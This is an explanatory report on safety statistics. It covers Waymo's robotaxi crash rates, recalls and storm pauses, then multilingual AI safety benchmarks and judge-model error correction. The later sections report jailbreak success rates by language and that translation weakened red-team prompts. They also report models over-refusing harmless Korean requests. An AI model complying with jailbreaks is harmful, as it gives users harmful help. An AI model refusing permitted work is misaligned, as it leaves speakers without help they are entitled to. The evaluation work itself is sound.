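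Austin's figure, 3% higher than the human rate, comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher.

Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers in Austin. If Waymo's true crash rate there were 32% of the human rate, as in the four cities together, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of two or more crashes in that distance. If the rate were twice the human rate, it would have about a one-in-four chance of two or fewer.

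AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* based half of its headline on these two crashes. The press release, IIHS's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less Often Than People* (2026), put Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4% above that of human drivers instead of 3% because of rounding, but it warned that the sample was small.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers differs between Phoenix and San Francisco by more than chance variation in Waymo's crash counts can explain. Most of the difference comes from the human crash rate, which is almost twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates in the two cities, 1.10 and 1.56, are close enough that chance could explain the difference between them.

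Some of the difference in human crash rates between cities may come from the records. Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the Phoenix figure may include more minor crashes. Estimated human mileage also changed abruptly in 2024, falling by 18% in Phoenix and rising by 29% in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in state reporting, though their checks found little effect on the overall result. The effect can be larger in a single city. Waymo's 2024 rate in San Francisco was 31% below the human rate for that year, but 48% below the human rate for 2023.

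### Reweighting the human benchmark

The overall benchmark of 4.06 pools human crashes and miles across the four cities, so each city counts in proportion to how much people drive there. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. A fairer benchmark would weight each city's human crash rate by its share of Waymo's miles.

This requires the same weighted sum as for the delivery robot, with cities as the conditions. Teoh and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but their appendix contains the crash counts and mileage needed for it.

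| City | Human rate | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo miles | Adds to original benchmark | Adds to reweighted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 4.63 | 42.9% | 56.5% | 1.99 | 2.62 |
| San Francisco | 2.40 | 12.1% | 32.1% | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Los Angeles | 4.01 | 40.8% | 10.3% | 1.64 | 0.42 |
| Austin | 3.48 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| All four | | 100% | 100% | 4.06 | 3.84 |

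The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. Dividing Waymo's 1.28 by 3.84 gives a ratio of 0.33, so the reduction is about 67% instead of 68%. The 95% interval for the ratio becomes about 0.26 to 0.43.

The change is small because two shifts nearly cancel out. Waymo drives a larger share of its miles both in Phoenix, where the human rate is highest, and in San Francisco, where it is lowest. Weighting by city and year together gives a benchmark of about 4.12 and a reduction of about 69%, although this calculation relies more on the doubtful mileage figures for 2024.

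Weighting between cities therefore has little effect here, but weighting within them matters much more, as the time-of-day study found when it matched districts and hours. Teoh and colleagues could not make that adjustment because their human mileage was not broken down by hour. In their data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do relatively badly at night or may simply drive more then, and the crash shares alone are not enough to tell which.

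### Objections to the IIHS comparison

Waymo was the only company in the study that published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Cruise, a rival that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few. Teoh and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to Waymo. They want regulators to require every company to report its miles by month, location and type of operation.

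Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by the company's own researchers. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its true crash rate would be 10% higher, which would raise the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.35. The mileage would have to be overstated by a factor of three to remove the difference.

The decision about which crashes count is a greater source of doubt, and Teoh and colleagues call its subjectivity perhaps their main limitation. Waymo had 372 driverless incidents in the final sample. Its rate would be 7.4 per million miles if all of them counted, well above the human rate of 4.06, and 0.5 if only the 25 that the researchers were sure about counted. Teoh and colleagues say that they chose the cautious option by including every "maybe", and that studies using other methods have reached similar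 results.

They also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the reports. These signs appeared in 16% of the incidents coded as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the reportable group. They reasonably take the rising percentages as evidence of consistent coding. They also suggest that they may have counted too many crashes, but this is less clear because the "not reportable" group is so large that its 16% amounts to about 92 incidents. Across all three groups, about 180 incidents showed signs of police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted.

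Jang (2026), an independent researcher, repeated the classification with a language model in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Using a written version of the reasonable-person standard, the model classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, there would be about 79 of them and the reduction would be about 61%. Jang also found that the companies' accounts of incidents often leave out relevant facts. In 46% of incidents where other fields of the report named a police agency, the account never mentioned the police and the model classed the incident as not reportable.

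So the true reduction may be smaller than 68%. But for there to be no reduction, about 203 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents would have to be reportable. That is more than three times as many as Teoh and colleagues counted, and Jang's reading also gives far fewer than 203.

Empty cars also complicate the injury comparison. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, and they acknowledge that empty cars explain part of this difference. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board.

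Jang estimated the effect using 167 relatively serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Occupied cars may also drive different routes at different hours, so occupancy alone may not explain this part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues reply that having fewer people at risk can be a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. The objection about empty cars applies much less to the 68% figure, which includes crashes without injuries.

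The human benchmark covers a wider area than Waymo's service did. For San Francisco, it includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. Teoh and colleagues consider the region a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it, and they note that matching the areas more closely would have required more assumptions about mileage. Comparing Waymo with the whole region shows how its crash rate differs from that of the average driver there, but it cannot separate how well Waymo's software drives from how difficult its streets are.

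### Waymo's own figures to June 2026

Waymo puts its driverless total at 271.3 million miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. By Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The previous update, Waymo's *From the Road* (2026), covered about 220 million miles and reported almost the same reductions.

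The company's results for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, are as follows.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
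| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Robotaxis have now driven 38 times as many miles in Austin as the IIHS study covered there. The rates imply about 11 injury crashes over those miles, compared with about 68 for average human drivers. This is much better evidence than two crashes, although it comes from the company and covers only injury crashes.

Across cities, the highest human benchmark rate is 3.4 times the lowest, while Waymo's highest rate is less than 1.7 times its lowest. Most of the variation in the "reduction" column therefore comes from human driving and how Waymo measures it.

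Estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco differ more than fivefold depending on how it is measured. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 per million miles, the lowest of their four cities, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, the highest of its five. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but without it the rate would still be about 4.6. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo (2025) introduced this weighting on its safety page that March and published the mileage for each area, so other researchers can repeat the adjustment. The page still doesn't adjust for the time of day.

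The choice of benchmark also changes which city shows the largest reduction in injury crashes. With the injury rates from Teoh and colleagues as the benchmark, Waymo's reduction was larger in Phoenix (81%) than in San Francisco (76%), but in Waymo's current figures it is much larger in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for only 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. If the San Francisco benchmark were half as high, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to roughly 75%.

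For the rarest crashes, some city results are still as uncertain as Austin's once were. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. But a fleet crashing at the human rate would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same distance, and would have about a 15% chance of having none.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities that Waymo enters later, or to other companies' cars. Waymo's injury rate in Atlanta, which was not in their study, is within the range of the other four cities. This is encouraging, but none of the five cities gets much snow, and a forecast for a new city would need a prediction interval.

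## Robotaxis in floods, snow and road works

Most of the miles behind Waymo's crash rate are ordinary driving, so the rate is weak evidence of how safe its cars are in conditions they rarely encounter. In 2026 its cars drove into floodwater in Texas and Georgia, and into closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. Waymo issued two recalls that year, each covering nearly 4,000 vehicles, and its cars had similar problems after both.

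### The flood recall and the storms that followed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect.

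On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The filing lists no change to how a car responds once it reaches the water. NHTSA wrote in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy. The April measures mainly restricted where and when the cars could drive, though some news reports described them as a software fix.

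The restrictions failed within a month, on 20 May, when more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour and several Waymo cars got stuck. One needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up for a time, the company said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent any flash flood advisory. The company also uses other weather information, but it didn't keep these cars out of the water.

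Waymo paused its Atlanta service for a week. By 22 May it had also paused service in Austin, Dallas and Houston, citing forecasts of severe weather. Its San Antonio service had been paused since late April. Including Nashville, Waymo paused service in six cities.

San Francisco flooded on 18 November, when 2.31 inches of rain fell downtown, nearly the city's average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. At least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor, Daniel Lurie. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote operators moved her car to the right-hand lane. Waymo stopped the service at about 11 am and reopened it the next day.

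The following week, Waymo closed its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, this time before the next storms and unusually high tides arrived. It gave no date for reopening.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The first incidents in its second recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened in April 2026. Six times that month, five of them on the same day, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures.

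On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off closed lanes. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

This time the remedy changed the driving software. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

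On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by banning Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It announced the ban on 17 November and called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".

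*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. California's ban does not affect ordinary streets. It lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problems, and it was still in force on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

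### Why the crash rate missed these problems

The IIHS study left out freeways, so its result could not reflect a fault in how the cars handle freeway road works.

Floods can occur on the streets that the study did cover, but they are rare. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of Waymo's 50 million miles in the study had been on streets at risk of flooding during heavy rain, and that the crash rate there was 100 times the average. Those 5,000 miles would have produced 0.64 crashes on average, compared with 64 in the whole study. They would have raised the overall crash rate by only about 1%, and more likely than not, none of the crashes would have happened on them.

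Teoh and colleagues recorded the road surface for each crash, and 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes (3.1%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. As with crashes in the dark, it is hard to tell whether the lower share means that Waymo's cars do slightly better in the wet, because neither Waymo nor the public statistics break down mileage by road surface.

The missing mileage could reverse the conclusion. If 1% of Waymo's miles were on wet roads, two crashes would mean 4 per million wet miles, about three times its rate on dry roads. If 5% were, the rate would be 0.8 per million, well below the dry rate. Even with the right mileage, a rate based on two crashes would be very imprecise. Most wet roads are also nowhere near flooded, so a low crash rate on damp streets would be weak evidence of how the car handles deep water.

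Many of the 2026 events would not have counted toward a crash rate anyway, because nothing collided. Waymo said that the November incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. A car that stops in a flooded junction can block traffic or an ambulance without touching anything. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* described Waymo cars in San Francisco stopping in junctions where the traffic lights had gone out during a power cut in December 2025. Those stops do not appear in a crash rate either. This is a problem of construct validity, because a crash count does not measure obstruction or narrow escapes, however many miles the cars drive.

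The car in San Antonio is also missing from the published record because Waymo publishes mileage for only five areas, and San Antonio is not one of them. Even if researchers counted the accident as a crash, they would have no local mileage from which to calculate a crash rate.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate can fall while its cars have a serious fault. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported the ban alongside the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

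Waymo concluded from a single flooded road that all 3,791 recalled cars shared a defect, because the defect was in their common driving system. One person driving into a flood is much weaker evidence about other drivers. Shared software can also cause failures to cluster, as when seven cars failed in construction zones on one day. The usual confidence interval for a crash rate assumes that crashes are independent, so it would be too narrow if they clustered in the same way.

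None of this shows that Waymo's cars handle floods or road works worse than people do. Human drivers also get stuck in floodwater, and a fair comparison would need to count how many got stuck in the same storms and how many miles people drove.

### Snow in Denver

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles. Passengers ride in the Ojai, Waymo's newest vehicle, which has improved equipment for cleaning its sensors in snow, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026).

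Waymo's cars had been driving in Denver since September 2025 with employees behind the wheel, partly to test how they coped with winter weather, as Westword's *No-mo drivers* explained before the launch. But the public crash rate covers only driverless miles, so it leaves out that winter of supervised driving. In late November 2026, almost three months after the launch, Waymo was still testing its cars in snow.

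CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* cited the 68% reduction from the IIHS study. That figure comes from four cities with little snow. It is reasonable evidence about Denver's dry streets if the Ojai drives at least as well as the older cars. For snow, Waymo, like the delivery robot's makers, has no published failure rate.

### Crash rates for a fleet that stops in storms

Waymo could avoid much of the danger in Denver by keeping its cars off the road when it snows, as it does when floods threaten. Its crash rate would then cover only the conditions in which it chose to drive. If the fleet stopped for every storm, the rate would not measure how well the cars handle storms.

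Waymo has good reasons to pause service. Its cars are meant to drive themselves only under specified conditions, which can include the weather, and to stay parked otherwise. San Francisco officials asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel during the late November storms, and Lurie welcomed Waymo's decision to stop. The company said in a blog post that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". For passengers, the relevant crash rate is also that of the rides Waymo actually offers.

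Pausing doesn't seem to have distorted the IIHS comparison much either. The human crash rate includes crashes in bad weather, which a robotaxi fleet may avoid. Removing all the human crashes on wet roads from the benchmark while keeping all the human miles would be more generous to human drivers than any real adjustment. Even then, the human rate would fall only from 4.06 to about 3.86 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to 67%.

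One objection to pausing service during storms is that it leaves the cars' performance in storms unmeasured, while some cars end up in storms anyway. A pause protects cars only if it begins before the water rises. Waymo's pause in Atlanta began too late, and in San Francisco at least five cars got stuck even though Waymo had expected the storm and reduced its fleet. Streets can also flood without rain. Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

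Stopping was probably the safest choice on each of those days, but the decision to stop is part of the safety system, so safety measurements should include its failures too. Waymo says its cars can drive in heavy rain and that it pauses them out of caution when rain is intense or flash floods are possible. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the fleet's safety in bad weather comes from good driving and how much from staying parked.

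An invented example shows what would help. Two fleets have the same number of cars, total mileage and crash rate, and each had two cars stuck in floodwater over a year.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours paused for weather | 10 | 300 |
| Miles driven in heavy rain | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Cars stuck in floodwater | 2 | 2 |
| Cars stuck per 100,000 miles in heavy rain | 1 | 100 |

Fleet A's record shows that its cars can usually drive through heavy rain. Fleet B relies on staying parked, and the few of its cars that a storm catches on the road get stuck far more often than Fleet A's. Neither the crash rate nor the number of stuck cars is enough on its own to distinguish the two fleets.

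Making this comparison for real robotaxis would require companies to publish their miles by weather and road surface. Teoh and colleagues' proposal to report mileage by month and location would help, but a monthly total is too coarse for a storm that floods streets in a single morning. Companies would also need to report when each pause began and ended, what prompted it, and how many cars were still on the road when flooding started. In San Francisco, five stuck cars would be 10% of a fleet of 50 but 1% of a fleet of 500. The count of stuck cars should include those that remote operators moved as well as those that needed recovery. For road works, companies would need to report how many construction zones the cars encountered and how many they wrongly entered.

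## Safety benchmarks in different languages

Researchers wrote many of the best-known safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, in English, but anyone can type to an online chatbot in any language it partly understands. The company that puts the chatbot online has less control over how people use it than Waymo has over its cars, because Waymo decides which cities they serve and when they stay parked.

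In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), a group of government bodies that test AI models, published the first findings of a joint exercise on whether safety scores hold in other languages. The group, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published the full results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

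### The joint exercise in ten languages

Singapore's institute led the exercise and tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model abandon its rules). Some prompts were harmless.

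The institutes translated the prompts with software and human translators, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. For example, the Cantonese team translated 148.

A judge model marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators then did the same. An acceptable answer was relevant and didn't enable or encourage harm. When the two disagreed, the human marking overrode the model's.

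On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Scores in most languages, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, were slightly below the English score, but every language was within roughly 10–15% of it.

The gaps between languages were larger within categories than overall, and in some categories the models did better in other languages than in English. The overall difference between French and English was about 1 percentage point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. Privacy results were unusually weak in English, about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

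Jailbreaking produced the largest gaps. Japan's team found that jailbreak prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. In the Korean tests, annotators found 127 cases where a jailbreak succeeded in only one of the two languages. The Korean prompt succeeded in 98 of them, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

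The results come from a single run in each language, and often from a single annotator. The institutes attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from the annotators.

The models also often replied in English. One did so for 62% of the Japanese prompts in one data set, and one for over 75% of the Telugu prompts. A score for Telugu can therefore be based mostly on English answers.

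### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In 2023 the safety gap between English and low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, was very large. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) put 315 harmful questions to two OpenAI models. Both gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time in English, but in Bengali the rates were 28% for ChatGPT and 13% for GPT-4. Yong, Menghini and Bach found an even larger gap that year, from under 1% in English to 79% in low-resource languages, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

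By 2026 the safety gap between English and other languages had nearly disappeared for some of the strongest closed models, but it remained for many open ones. Some models had become less safe in English than in other languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the 2026 studies. It reused the 315 questions from 2023 in ten languages and collected 1.9 million answers from 16 models, which were run with different settings for how random their answers are, making 61 configurations in total. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would suggest.

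22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali because it didn't understand the questions. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, too few to explain the difference. Of the 22 configurations that first showed the pattern, 16 were versions of Grok, so the pattern was less general than that count suggests. On a second set of questions, 22 configurations again showed the pattern, this time including eight from the GPT family.

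*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers more powerful models. It compares safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on 2,680 prompts in English and three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both sets. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average across the four languages than in English alone.

Including English in the four-language score makes the gap between English and the other languages look smaller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four. English supplied a quarter of the prompts, so the average for the other three languages must have been about 0.49. GPT-5.5's perfect scores are encouraging, but they cover only four languages and are weak evidence of how it behaves in the many others that people use.

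*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that Olmo, an open model, gave unsafe answers to none of the harmful prompts in one English test, but to 13.7% of them after translation. Llama, another open model, was instead most vulnerable in English. The safety gap between two languages in one model is therefore poor evidence of the gap between the same languages in another.

### Less safety training, or a different request

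Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they have more material for this in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training improved behaviour more in high-resource languages. But a model can also answer a translated prompt differently because the translation slightly changed the request.

To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability of a safe answer depends on the following difference:

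(model's general safety + its adjustment for this language) − (prompt's difficulty in English + difficulty of this language + extra difficulty of this prompt in this language)

In the statistical model, prompts can also differ in how sharply they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. The language terms account for a tested model failing on most Swahili prompts, while the last term accounts for it failing on one Swahili prompt that it handles well in English, which a bad translation could cause.

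Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that last term. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values, so they matter for individual prompts but probably not for most of the gap. The language terms are harder to interpret because they show that a model is less safe in Swahili overall, but not whether a lack of safety training is the reason.

Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer. Canada's annotator for Telugu marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. A model that understood Telugu better might give more harmful answers, unless its developers had also improved its safety training.

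The joint exercise includes examples of how small differences in wording can change a request. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and doesn't suggest a crime. Some prompts about Japanese people were translated into Telugu via English, and one of the models misread a name as that of a bank. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although people often chat in a substantially different informal style.

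Translation can also weaken a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks concerning weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information. They scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average. Most earlier studies had found the opposite.

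The red-teamers had refined the English prompts through repeated attempts against leading American models, so the exact wording mattered. When Lee and colleagues reduced each prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences, the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. The average was small because closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while open models complied 6.0 points more often. The open models probably seemed safer in Korean in the original test because translation had made the prompts less effective.

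Lee and colleagues also varied the setting separately from the language, for instance by replacing an American military site with a Korean one in an English prompt. This lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, local references made one open model, Apertus-8B, less safe in every language shown, but made most of the other models safer in most languages. A literal translation of an American scenario therefore doesn't show how a model handles the requests that people in Korea would make.

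A model can also give harmful answers less often because it refuses more requests of every kind. Some models in the Korean study refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, which makes them less useful to Korean speakers.

### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

A judge model that makes more mistakes in one language than in another can create a false gap in measured safety between the two languages or hide a real one. In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was at most 5% in the other four languages, including English. Some of these disagreements were about whether an answer counted as a refusal, not whether it was harmful. In French, they agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

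The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the beginning of an answer. It flagged a Farsi story about an Afghan hero using illegal ammunition but not the English version, whose hero had a Western name.

Japan's team published enough detail to calculate the judge's error rates on 400 answers from each model.

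| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Harmful answers that the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
| Harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed about half of the harmful answers from one model and almost two-thirds of those from the other. The true miss rates may be higher, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked and may sometimes have deferred to them.

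Statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to judge models. It uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. The judge's measured rate combines the harmful answers it catches with the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

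measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge flags 8% of a model's answers as harmful in each of two languages. In the first language, the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.98, so the corrected rate of harmful answers is 0.06 / 0.88, or about 6.8%. In the second, its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.92, so the corrected rate is 0 / 0.62, or 0%, because a judge with that specificity would flag 8% of answers even if none were harmful.

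That 0% is only an estimate. If testers had measured the specificity on 200 harmless answers, its true value could easily be 0.95, which would make the corrected rate 4.6%. If the judge had flagged fewer than 8% of the answers in the second language, the formula would give a negative rate, which analysts usually replace with zero.

The correction needs human labels in each language, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity in English may not hold in Telugu. Estimating sensitivity can take many labels. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, 400 labelled answers will contain only about 20 harmful ones, and a sensitivity of 0.70 estimated from those 20 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.90.

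Testers may need separate labels for each model too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. In the Japanese data, using the judge's sensitivity on Model 1 to correct Model 2's rate of harmful answers gives 5.4%, but the annotators found 7.5%. With so few harmful answers, chance could explain the difference in sensitivity between the two models, but the corrected rate would still be too low.

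The newer studies have only partly checked their judges. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 300 answers, 30 per language, and found 93% to 97% agreement. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the evaluators used Google Translate for the other non-English answers. Many of the models gave unsafe answers only 2% to 7% of the time, so the judge's errors could be as large as the rates it was measuring. Grok's gap of almost 10 points between English and Bengali is much harder to explain by judge error. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of answers from models that did worst in English and confirmed the labels.

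Lee and colleagues tested judge models in panels of three. They scored each panel with F1, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The best panel on the original English prompts scored 0.88, but it scored only 0.75 on Korean prompts with Korean settings. They therefore chose a different panel whose scores varied less.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers in English but some in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The highest rate, 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, comes from 6 answers out of 25. A 95% interval that accounts only for sampling error runs from about 9% to 45%. The rate also depends on the judge's labels for those six answers, which no Yoruba speaker had checked.

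The zero for English also needs checking. A judge that misses most harmful answers may flag none in a small sample, and the formula can't correct for those misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

### When laws and norms change what counts as harm

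Even a perfect judge could give different verdicts on the same answer in different countries. Canada's Cantonese annotator found that a prompt about using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, 50 years after his death. Britain protects works for 70 years, so an answer that reproduced the whole poem could still infringe copyright there.

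Language is also a poor guide to which law applies. French, for example, is an official language in 27 countries. The Cantonese team translated its prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

Differences in norms are harder to see than differences in laws. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but only mildly disagreed with it in Farsi. Both answers were acceptable under the exercise's guidelines, though the annotator worried that the Farsi one could reinforce sexist beliefs. In another case, English and French annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

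A safety score measures different things in countries that define harm differently. Suppose a model gives the same 1,000 answers in two countries, and 60 count as harmful in the first but only 20 in the second. If people use the model equally in both countries, the combined rate of harmful answers is 4%. If the second country later accounts for three-quarters of use, the rate falls to 3%, even though the answers haven't changed.

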